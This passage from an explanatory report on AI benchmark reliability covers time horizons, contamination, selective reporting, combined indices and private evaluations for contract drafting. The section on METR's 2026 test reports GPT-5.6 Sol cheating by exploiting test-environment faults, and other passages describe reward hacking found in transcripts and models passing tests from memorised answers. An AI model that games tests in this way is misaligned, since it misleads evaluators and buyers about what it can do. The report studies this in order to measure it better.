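The largest uncertainty is probably whose working time the hours measure. METR uses the time a skilled newcomer would take, and the contractors in its small study took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. OpenAI's September post refers only to the time "a human" would take. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who knows the company's code well, a two-hour task there might count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale. This alone would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to between two and seven, and could close the 18-fold gap at 50%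 success. If the estimates describe a newcomer, the adjustment doesn't apply and agents really are much worse at these tasks.

Naam acknowledges this difference, which he puts at up to tenfold, and fairly replies that his ratios are larger, although METR's range goes above ten. Errors in METR's human times add further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, widening Naam's gap. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although ErnestScribbler couldn't test how it would change if METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks.

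Naam's figures are therefore good evidence that a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can be left alone with a week of office work. They are weaker evidence that agents perform 33 or 41 times worse at work than in tests, because the workplace data and the tests define success differently and probably measure human time differently too. Naam also finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, overestimated task lengths more than a hundredfold compared with the workplace data. That is a problem for the forecast, but METR's measurements could be correct even if people extrapolated them badly.

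The data also come from only two companies, both AI developers. Their researchers are unusually skilled at using agents and can choose the tools to suit them, so an ordinary firm might see lower success rates on tasks of the same length. But its tasks may be easier than research on the next generation of models.

### Trials with experienced developers

A buyer wants to know whether people get more done with AI than without it, which a success rate doesn't measure. An agent that fails half its tasks can still save time if its failures are easy to spot and quick to fix, but having to read everything an agent writes can waste time even if it usually succeeds.

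METR tested this directly in early 2025 with a trial that randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each job. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The models of early 2025 are long out of date, so the figure is a poor guide to current tools, but the trial is still a useful example of good test results not leading to faster work. One likely reason is that the developers already knew their code. If a maintainer can make a change in an hour that would take a contractor five, an AI tool that matches the contractor's work can save the maintainer much less time than it could save the contractor.

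METR's follow-up suggests that newer models speed developers up meaningfully. But METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable, partly because some developers declined to take part, or kept jobs out of the study, when they expected AI to speed up the work. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour jobs, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest. With AI, the list takes eight hours instead of ten. If the developer keeps those four jobs out of the trial, the researchers will find no benefit.

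Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each job a poor measure of the time saved. A developer might finish three jobs in parallel in two hours, when each would have taken an hour on its own. Each job seems to have taken twice as long, even though the developer saved an hour overall.

METR is changing the design of its studies and has explored alternatives, including automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave. Such analysis would not require developers to work without AI, but it would share a problem with OpenAI's data, because someone or something would have to estimate how long the work would have taken a person. A company running its own trial can avoid some of these problems by counting how much acceptable work a team finishes in a month, including jobs that its staff would refuse to do without AI.

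## Why scores lose information over time, and what combined indices add

Public benchmark scores are harder to compare over time than a company's counts of its own finished work, which can be made the same way every year. Models improve, test tasks spread across the internet, and developers learn which scores attract attention. As a result, a correct score can give a buyer much less information than it would have when the benchmark was new.

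### When every model scores close to 100%

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. They become hard to use some time before any model scores 100%.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. One scored 97% and the other 98%, and between them they solved every puzzle. On a set of 100 puzzles, the first person would have failed three that the second solved, and the second would have failed two that the first solved. Five puzzles can't be split more evenly than three to two, so the scores give no real reason to think that either person is better, and the same is true of two models with these scores.

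A bigger test would help, but it would need about 1,900 questions for a gap between 97% and 98% to exceed the usual 95% margin of error, assuming the two models' errors are independent. Going from 97% to 98% multiplies a model's odds of a right answer by about 1.5. On a harder test, the same improvement in odds would take a model from 50% to 60%, and about 180 questions would be enough to detect it.

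Faulty questions make the problem worse. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that scores 99% must have given some of those wrong answers.

### When the answers are in the training data

ARC Prize keeps its test puzzles private so that no model can memorise them. Chollet and colleagues describe a kind of contamination that this doesn't prevent. If the private puzzles closely resemble the public ones, a model trained on a lot of public material can do well on puzzles it has never seen.

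Chollet and colleagues believe this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's harness presents each grid as rows of numbers and doesn't mention ARC or its colours. Even so, Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC data, which isn't surprising for puzzles that have been public since 2019. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much the training helped or tell whether it was deliberate.

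They also argue that the reasoning of 2025's models depended on how thoroughly their training data covered a subject. If so, a high score on a familiar kind of puzzle is weak evidence about an unfamiliar kind. Models that had done equally well on ARC-AGI-2 got very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, which fits this explanation.

SWE-bench Verified had a more ordinary form of contamination. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. A model sees a description of each problem but not the tests its fix has to pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark.

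One reason was that some tests were unfair. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one case, the tests require a function named "get_annotation", a name missing from the problem description, so a working fix that uses another name fails.

The other reason was that models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or the task description word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID alone.

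These two faults reinforce each other, because a model that has memorized a project's history can pass an unfair test that a better programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't, and GPT-5.2 recalled it in its reasoning from a later version of the software.

The faulty problems in the audit make up about 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%, so unless some of that score came from memory, better programming could add only about three more points. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points contamination added. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that fewer tasks are faulty, 5% to 10%, but it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" too.

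### When a model cheats on the test

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had seen from any other public model in the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
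|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, and the two larger ones are far above the 16 hours at which its suite becomes unreliable. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is partly why the resulting interval extends to more than five working years. METR concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models.

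Counting the attempts as failures makes sense for a buyer, since a customer can't use a repair that passes the tests without fixing the problem. But Sol might have solved some of these tasks without cheating if it had tried, so 11.3 hours may understate what it can do. METR also thinks prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so the same model might cheat more or less often in a company's own software.

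### When developers choose what to announce

Suppose two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks and each scores higher on ten. Each developer can publish an accurate table showing only the ten benchmarks its model won.

A reader who just counts Claude Fable 5.2's wins at launch will overestimate its lead. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* (2026) has a table of ten results in which Anthropic's new model leads on nine. One of the nine is a cybersecurity score for Mythos 5.2, the version with lighter safeguards, which only approved organisations can use. Fable often refuses cybersecurity work, so its customers won't get that performance. Five of the 20 figures for OpenAI's and Google's models are missing, and two benchmarks carry the labels "relaxed score" and "offline set, partial". There may be innocent reasons for all of this. For example, a rival may never have published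 a figure, and the table includes a test that Google's model won.

Developers can also choose the settings in which a model is tested. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI led its announcement of the model with a record on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Sol scored 88.8, compared with 88.0 for GPT-5.5, and reached 91.9 in an "ultra mode" that divides the work among several agents. The mode therefore accounted for about three of the four points by which Sol beat the older model.

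Developers have run different numbers of tasks from the same benchmark. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because some tasks would not run properly on their systems. These omissions probably matter little. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks and calculates that this would change GPT-5 mini's score by only 0.1 points.

### Counter-measures and their costs

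Held-out tasks are the main protection against contamination, but someone has to write them from scratch, because models may already have trained on anything taken from public code. OpenAI calls this work resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. Keeping the tasks secret also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty ones, and the tasks may still leak. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge this risk for ARC Prize's semi-private set, because testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to its developer's servers.

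A new version of a benchmark gives scores room to rise again, but the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones, and the new version can have its own faults. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

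The audit makes the 80.3% score look slightly suspicious. Engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks to be broken, including 9.4% whose main fault was that incomplete repairs could pass. If the other broken tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 75%, so models were apparently passing some of them, perhaps by guessing or remembering the unstated requirements.

Finding such faults takes a lot of work. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, a total of 1,430 reviews for one benchmark. OpenAI notes that AI agents now make it practical to search for faults on this scale.

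Checking transcripts, the records of what an agent did, can expose reward hacking. METR uses AI models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. The roughly 1,000 runs for a model should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because of this review and partly because the testing software breaks down. Preventing some reward hacking takes less work. For example, Epoch AI cuts off network access during SWE-bench Verified and deletes each project's later history so that a model can't look up the human-written fix.

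Outside testers can run every model with the same settings and publish unflattering results. In February 2026, the SWE-bench team ran the current models in a single harness. Willison (2026) welcomed this in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* because the scores did not come from the AI companies themselves.

But testers who need unreleased models or internal data depend on the developer's cooperation. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to rely more on METR's judgement.

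### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI deals with saturation by combining scores from 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to its *Overview*. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, as long as enough models have scores on several of the same ones.

The method comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

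expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. METR's success curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task as the difficulty.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. On the easy one, an old model scores 50% and a newer model scores 88%, which puts the newer model 2 units higher. On the hard one, the newer model scores 27% and the latest model scores 73%, which puts the latest model another 2 units higher. The latest model is therefore 4 units above the old one, even though the two were never scored on the same benchmark.

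Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit all the known scores. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, scores 150, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. Because these two anchors are arbitrary, the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

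Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra has since roughly tied with Fable 5.2. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Fable 5.2 also ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index, scoring 65 on a different scale.

A combined index remains useful after its easier components are saturated, because the harder ones still distinguish the best models. It also limits the effect of a lucky result or a cherry-picked benchmark. But it can't correct for contamination that affects many of its components, since a model that has seen the answers will appear more capable than it is.

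A single number also hides differences between fields. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164 on the overall index. On Epoch's software engineering index, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A company choosing a coding agent by the overall index alone would have picked the model with the lower software score.

Small gaps aren't very stable either. Astra's overall score rose from 166 in Lee's analysis to 169 by November, more than the two points that had separated it from Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index but were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work tasks. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark, which makes comparisons more concrete.

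### Lewis on how much better

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that neither the index nor any other current measure lets us read Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra as an amount of capability. Epoch AI's *FAQ* encourages that reading by describing the scale as linear, so that in theory a ten-point jump is equally impressive anywhere on it.

If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but we can't conclude from the scores that she is 50% better. A test can rank people as long as scores generally rise with ability. It can measure the gaps between them only if every mark represents the same amount of ability, as every degree on a thermometer represents the same difference in temperature.

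A ten-point gain on a benchmark could be a trivial improvement or an enormous one, depending on the task. An autopilot that gets 99% of its control inputs right may be as useless as one that gets 90% right, because all the value is in the last fraction of a percent. For scientific breakthroughs, even a low success rate could be transformative.

The index's formula addresses this by converting scores into units of capability, but the size of each unit depends on the curve Epoch chose. With a slope of 1, the logistic curve makes the rise from 50% to 88% worth 2 units and the rise from 88% to 98% worth almost 2 more. On a straight line, the later rise would be worth about a quarter as much as the earlier one. Lewis notes that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, tried a straight line that levels off at both ends, which fitted the data about as well as the logistic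 curve.

Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because the overall picture hardly changes. He is more concerned that designers keep building benchmarks to distinguish between whichever models are current. Epoch's index shows progress speeding up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around the same time, and Lewis estimates that benchmarks released since then distinguish between models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. To separate a change in the models from a change in the tests, the formula has to assume that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. Lewis acknowledges that his evidence is far from conclusive, since a real acceleration could produce the same pattern.

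There is also some direct evidence against Epoch's claim about impressiveness. The Rosetta Stone paper estimates that GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 twice as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3, although many people were less impressed by the later jump. The paper suggests that sparse data on the older models may explain the mismatch. Lewis thinks the sizes of the jumps are largely products of the formula.

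METR's time horizon looks like a better candidate, because two hours is twice as long as one. But Lewis finds that a model's horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of METR's tasks it solves, so steady gains in the share of tasks solved become exponential growth in hours. He suggests this happens because the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them.

His best example uses METR's time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to time horizon, the 426-minute gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. If each doubling is an equal step, Opus 4.6 added 1.3 steps to the 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. METR's measurements are compatible with either interpretation.

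The first interpretation is less absurd than Lewis suggests. When a quantity grows exponentially, its latest increase can exceed all its earlier growth without making the quantity meaningless. But he is right that doubling a time horizon is different from doubling a capability, and METR measures only the horizon. His objection therefore applies when people use time horizons to measure general capability, but not when they use them literally, as the length of certain software tasks that an agent completes half the time. The index is more vulnerable to the objection because its points have no everyday meaning.

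This matters most for claims about the speed of progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The calculation used Anthropic's own benchmark index, and it makes sense only if a point on that index represents the same amount of improvement at every level. METR cautions that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Its overall conclusion is a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed.

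Lewis considers economic measures the least bad alternative because money at least measures what an improvement is worth to someone. A buyer can use an index to decide which of two models is probably better, but deciding whether that model is worth twice the price requires a quantity with a known value, such as the number of extra contracts a lawyer can approve in a week.

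## Using public scores in a product decision

The team that wants to automate its customer contracts can use public scores to decide which models to try, but it has to count the usable contracts itself. OpenAI's developer guide *Evaluation best practices* similarly distinguishes industry benchmarks, which compare models in isolation, from tests of one's own application. The better public scores predict results on private tasks, the more a buyer can rely on them.

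### How well public scores predict private results

Benchmarks tend to rank models in fairly similar orders. Epoch AI compared 17 of them and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. If scores follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, 0.73 means two tests put about three in four pairs of models in the same order. Even benchmarks from different categories had a median correlation of 0.68, so a maths score is some, though weak, evidence of how well a model handles contracts.

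The evidence on private tests is more mixed. *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026) covers small models that choose from a fixed list of answers. Among models of similar size, scores on a public index and private tests had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.98.

Agents' performance is harder to predict from public scores. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance, and the organisers compared public scores with scores on hidden tasks. For planning, the correlation was 0.69 across 20 teams, and the hidden scores averaged 11.3 points lower. For carrying out the plans, the correlation was −0.13, but only 13 teams had both scores and the 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. This evidence is too weak to support the conclusion in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench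 Challenge* (2026) that the public execution scores were "essentially uninformative".

Improving a benchmark doesn't necessarily make it more relevant. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested 23 models on four commonsense benchmarks, reworked versions of all four, and eight practical tasks that need common sense. The original benchmarks consistently predicted results on only a few of the eight tasks, and the reworked versions did no better. Combining benchmarks doesn't always help either. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, ranked near the bottom of Artificial Analysis's combined index but near the top on routine office tasks.

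In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) explains that a model does worse for a company than on a benchmark when the company's most common tasks are the ones the model handles worst. Suppose a model drafts 93% of standard contracts acceptably but only 60% of negotiated ones. It would score 80% on a test in which 60% of the contracts are standard, but 67% at a company where four contracts in five are negotiated. Gans therefore wants developers to publish scores by task category, so that buyers can weight them by their own mix of tasks.

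### Choosing what to test, and when

A correlation of around 0.7 is good enough for making a shortlist. The team might pick three or four models that do well on the public test closest to its work, including a cheap one, and ignore small differences in rank. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on a public leaderboard and found a statistically significant gap in only three, even before correcting for developers who test several versions and submit the best.

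Public scores also help a team decide when to test again. A clear jump on a relevant benchmark is a good reason to rerun a private test, particularly if the current model narrowly failed it. But a private test can also miss an improvement. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how the code-review company Qodo was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests gave models one try at short tasks, while the gains were on longer, more complex work. Qodo then built a new test to measure them.

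The third use is planning. Anthropic's engineers often build features that work "well enough" today, betting on what models will be able to do in a few months. They keep tests with low pass rates and rerun them when a new model appears. The contract team could do the same with its hardest negotiated contracts. METR's trend gives the team some reason to expect improvement, but not a way to predict when it will come.

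### Building a test from real contracts

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. This is a sensible way to debug an agent, but a set of failures will underestimate how often the agent succeeds. The team should estimate the success rate from a random sample of past requests. Suppose it draws 100, of which 60 are for standard contracts and 40 for negotiated ones.

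Each case should contain what the lawyer had when the request arrived: the customer's email, the quotation and the relevant templates. It must not contain the signed contract, because the model may copy it. Anthropic found a similar leak in its own tests, where Claude gained an advantage by reading the code history left by earlier attempts. In some cases, the right answer should be something other than a draft, such as asking which company is the buyer. Otherwise, the team may end up with an agent that drafts when it should ask.

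The next step is to write the acceptance criteria. OpenAI's business primer *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) says that tests "make fuzzy goals and abstract ideas specific and explicit". The fuzzy goal of "a good contract", for example, could become four criteria: the prices match the quotation, the liability cap is correct, no required clause is missing, and a lawyer would send the draft after at most five minutes of editing.

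Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. The team can check this by having two lawyers grade the same ten drafts, then rewrite any criterion on which they disagree. It should also grade a few contracts the company has already sent. If these fail, either the criteria are wrong or the contracts were bad.

Faulty grading can give a good model a low score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found ambiguous tasks, results that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With these problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

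A harness can change a score by tens of points, so the team should test the set-up it intends to use, with the same tools, document access and reasoning effort. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to grade every model in the same way, but says that whether to use identical prompts depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The team wants to know what each model can do in the finished product, so it can reasonably adapt the prompt to each model, provided it spends about the same time on each.

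The reviewers should grade blind. Someone else puts all the drafts into the same template, removes the model names, mixes in some drafts by colleagues and shuffles them. The scores on the colleagues' drafts give the company its own human baseline and show whether reviewers are holding the models to a standard that people don't meet.

An AI judge would be cheaper than human graders. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, based on a testing pilot in Singapore, argues that human grading alone will not scale, but that AI judges need careful design and calibration against people. Patel and colleagues cite a maintenance benchmark on which agreement involving an AI judge was 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement among human experts on the same sample was between 0.74 and 0.82. For contracts, an AI judge could check that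 the prices match, while lawyers decide whether the draft is fit to send.

Companies that want a fuller procedure can use IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's government that draw on tests by more than 30 companies. In the United States, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft four-stage method for designing assessments around an organisation's own goals.

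### What 100 contracts can show

Suppose reviewers accept 80 of model A's 100 drafts. The 95% confidence interval for its acceptance rate, calculated with the Wilson method, is about 71% to 87%. With 16 acceptances out of 20, the interval would be 58% to 92%. Halving the width of the first interval would take about 400 contracts.

Model B gets 74 acceptances. If the two models had drafted different contracts, the six-point gap would have a margin of error of nearly 12 points, so B could easily be the better model. Giving both models the same 100 requests allows a more sensitive comparison, because the team can set aside every contract on which the verdicts agree and look at the rest. This is McNemar's test. Several patterns are consistent with scores of 80 and 74:

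| Only A's draft accepted | Only B's draft accepted | Chance of a split this uneven if the models are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 8 | 2 | 11% |
| 20 | 14 | 39% |

In the first pattern, A is probably better. The last pattern shows that the models fail on different contracts, but it gives almost no evidence about which is better overall. The team might look for a rule that sends each kind of contract to the model that handles it well, and test that rule on new cases.

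Adding new contracts improves an estimate of the average more than repeating runs on the same ones. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* shows how to separate the variation between questions from a model's inconsistency on the same question. Suppose three-quarters of the variation in A's results is between contracts. Running each of the 100 contracts three times would reduce the standard error only from 4.0 to 3.7 points, while running 300 different contracts once each would reduce it to 2.3. The team still needs some repeats to measure consistency, so it might run 20 of the contracts three times and the others once.

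### The cost of review and errors

An acceptance rate doesn't show whether using the model saves time. Suppose A's 80 acceptances consist of 56 of the 60 standard contracts and 24 of the 40 negotiated ones. A negotiated contract takes a lawyer 120 minutes to draft and 20 minutes to review. If 60% of the model's drafts are usable and the lawyer rewrites the rest from scratch, the expected human time per contract is:

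20 + 0.4 × 120 = 68 minutes

This saves 52 minutes, and the model's fee probably makes little difference to the saving. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of the human cost. If that held for contracts, the fee would equal less than four minutes of the lawyer's pay. Review and rework cost far more. They are also why GPT-5's huge speed advantage on GDPval nearly disappeared once OpenAI included them.

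The 60% acceptance rate comes from only 40 contracts, so its 95% interval is wide, from 45% to 74%. Expected time would be 86 minutes at a 45% acceptance rate and 51 minutes at 74%. Both are well under 120 minutes, so the team doesn't need a more precise acceptance rate to decide.

Errors that the reviewer misses matter much more. Suppose 5% of contracts go out with a serious mistake, such as the liability cap with a missing zero, and each mistake takes 1,200 minutes to put right:

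68 + 0.05 × 1,200 = 128 minutes

The company would now be better off without the model. The break-even rate is 52 / 1,200, or 4.3%.

The team needs the lawyers' error rate as well as the model's, because lawyers make mistakes too. If 2% of the contracts they draft themselves contain an equally serious error, a human-drafted contract takes an average of 144 minutes once those errors are counted, and using the model is again faster.

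A longer review may reduce the total time. If reviewing for 40 minutes instead of 20 caught four-fifths of the serious errors, and the lawyer redrafted those contracts, the expected time would be about 105 minutes. That is less than the 128 minutes with the shorter review, but the overall saving would be only 15 minutes.

Asking the model for a second draft when the first fails may also help. If the second attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, the expected time, before counting undetected errors, would fall from 68 to 47 minutes. But failures tend to cluster, and if the second attempt rescued only 20% of the failed drafts, the expected time would be 66 minutes, a two-minute saving that would hardly justify the extra step.

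Raising reliability from 95% to 100% can therefore be far more valuable than raising it from 40% to 45%, as METR (2026) observes in a note on measures of agent ability. In the contract example, raising the usable share from 40% to 45% would save six minutes per contract, while eliminating the 5% of undetected errors would save an hour.

The test is weakest on this rate. An ordinary review leaves the errors it misses uncounted, so a senior lawyer would have to go through the accepted drafts much more slowly. Even if that lawyer found no serious error in any of the 40 negotiated cases, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. Getting that upper limit below the break-even rate would take 68 cases without a serious error. A cautious company would start with a second review of every negotiated contract and drop it only after enough live cases had shown no serious errors.

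### METR's expenditure horizon

Most public scores leave out what it would cost to have people do the work. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure that includes it, called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and human workers achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent is better value than people below that budget but not above it. If s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending *x* dollars and s_H(x) is the human score for the same money, the horizon is the largest *x* at which s_A(x) is at least s_H(x).

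METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated the cost of human progress by interviewing two prolific contributors and having an AI model estimate the work behind each entry. The estimate was about 16 hours of work per 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

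Six AI models then started from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend about $10,000 on model fees and compute. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed gains at first, but these disappeared when METR reran the results, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the highest, with a final speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 with a speedup of about 1%.

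A horizon of $3,300 is a break-even point, and the best budget is usually smaller. Suppose an agent's first $500 buys a 1% speedup, and the next $2,800 buys another 0.32%. People would charge $3,300 for the same total, so a company saves nothing by spending that much on the agent. If it stops the agent at $500 and pays people $800 for the remaining 0.32%, it saves $2,000.

The NanoGPT figures are rough, mainly because the human cost is uncertain:

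| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The contest's maintainer would also have accepted only part of the work, which produced about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Other choices made the agents look expensive. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of most runs' costs, and METR thinks its harness was inefficient, although it doubts that a better one would change the horizons dramatically. The study measured agents working alone, but most companies would have people work with them. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR had not tested the newest models at the time, including Claude Opus 5.

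On some problems, models may already be too good for the expenditure horizon to measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose and interpret AI experiments, while a separate coding agent carried them out. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time of the best human expert to reach the same score. Its runs cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for the experts. If an agent beats people at every budget, the cost curves never cross and the expenditure horizon has no finite value. In its note, METR suggests comparing the cost of reaching a fixed score in such cases.

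Both studies used problems with a clear numerical score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of an older model, Opus 5, fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the effect. Contracts have no such score, so the contract team can't take an expenditure horizon from either study. But it can use the same method: record how much each extra dollar of model use raises the acceptance rate, and stop when the same dollar spent on a lawyer's time would raise it more.

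### Are private tests worth the trouble?

A sceptic could object that a private test is small, expensive and soon out of date. Each complaint is partly right.

A sample of 100 contracts has a margin of error of about eight points. That is smaller than the error in the earlier example, where the 80% score was 13 points too high for a company with mostly negotiated contracts. A larger public benchmark would not fix that error if its mix of tasks were still wrong. The more serious danger is that a team will keep adjusting its prompts until they suit its own test. *Joint or Per-Option?* describes internal tests that overestimated models' private scores by 5.6 to 7.1 points and ranked two training methods in the wrong order. The contract team should adjust its prompts on a separate set of 20 or 30 contracts and not use the 100 until it is ready to choose.

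Models change quickly, but past requests and acceptance criteria last much longer. According to Anthropic, teams with their own tests can adopt a new model in days, while others face weeks of testing. A case that a model already passes reliably is still useful for checking that an update hasn't made things worse. The team can replace some of the contracts every few months as its products and customers change.

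Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how many contracts the company signs. If two models each draft 100 contracts and repeat 20 of them twice, they produce 280 drafts. Another 20 by colleagues bring the total to 300, and grading them at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours. At 52 minutes saved per contract, the company would recover that time after about 115 negotiated contracts, or later if some contain undetected errors. The test is worthwhile for a company that signs a thousand contracts a year, but one that signs 50 would do better to try a shortlisted model on 20 past requests and have a lawyer read everything it writes.
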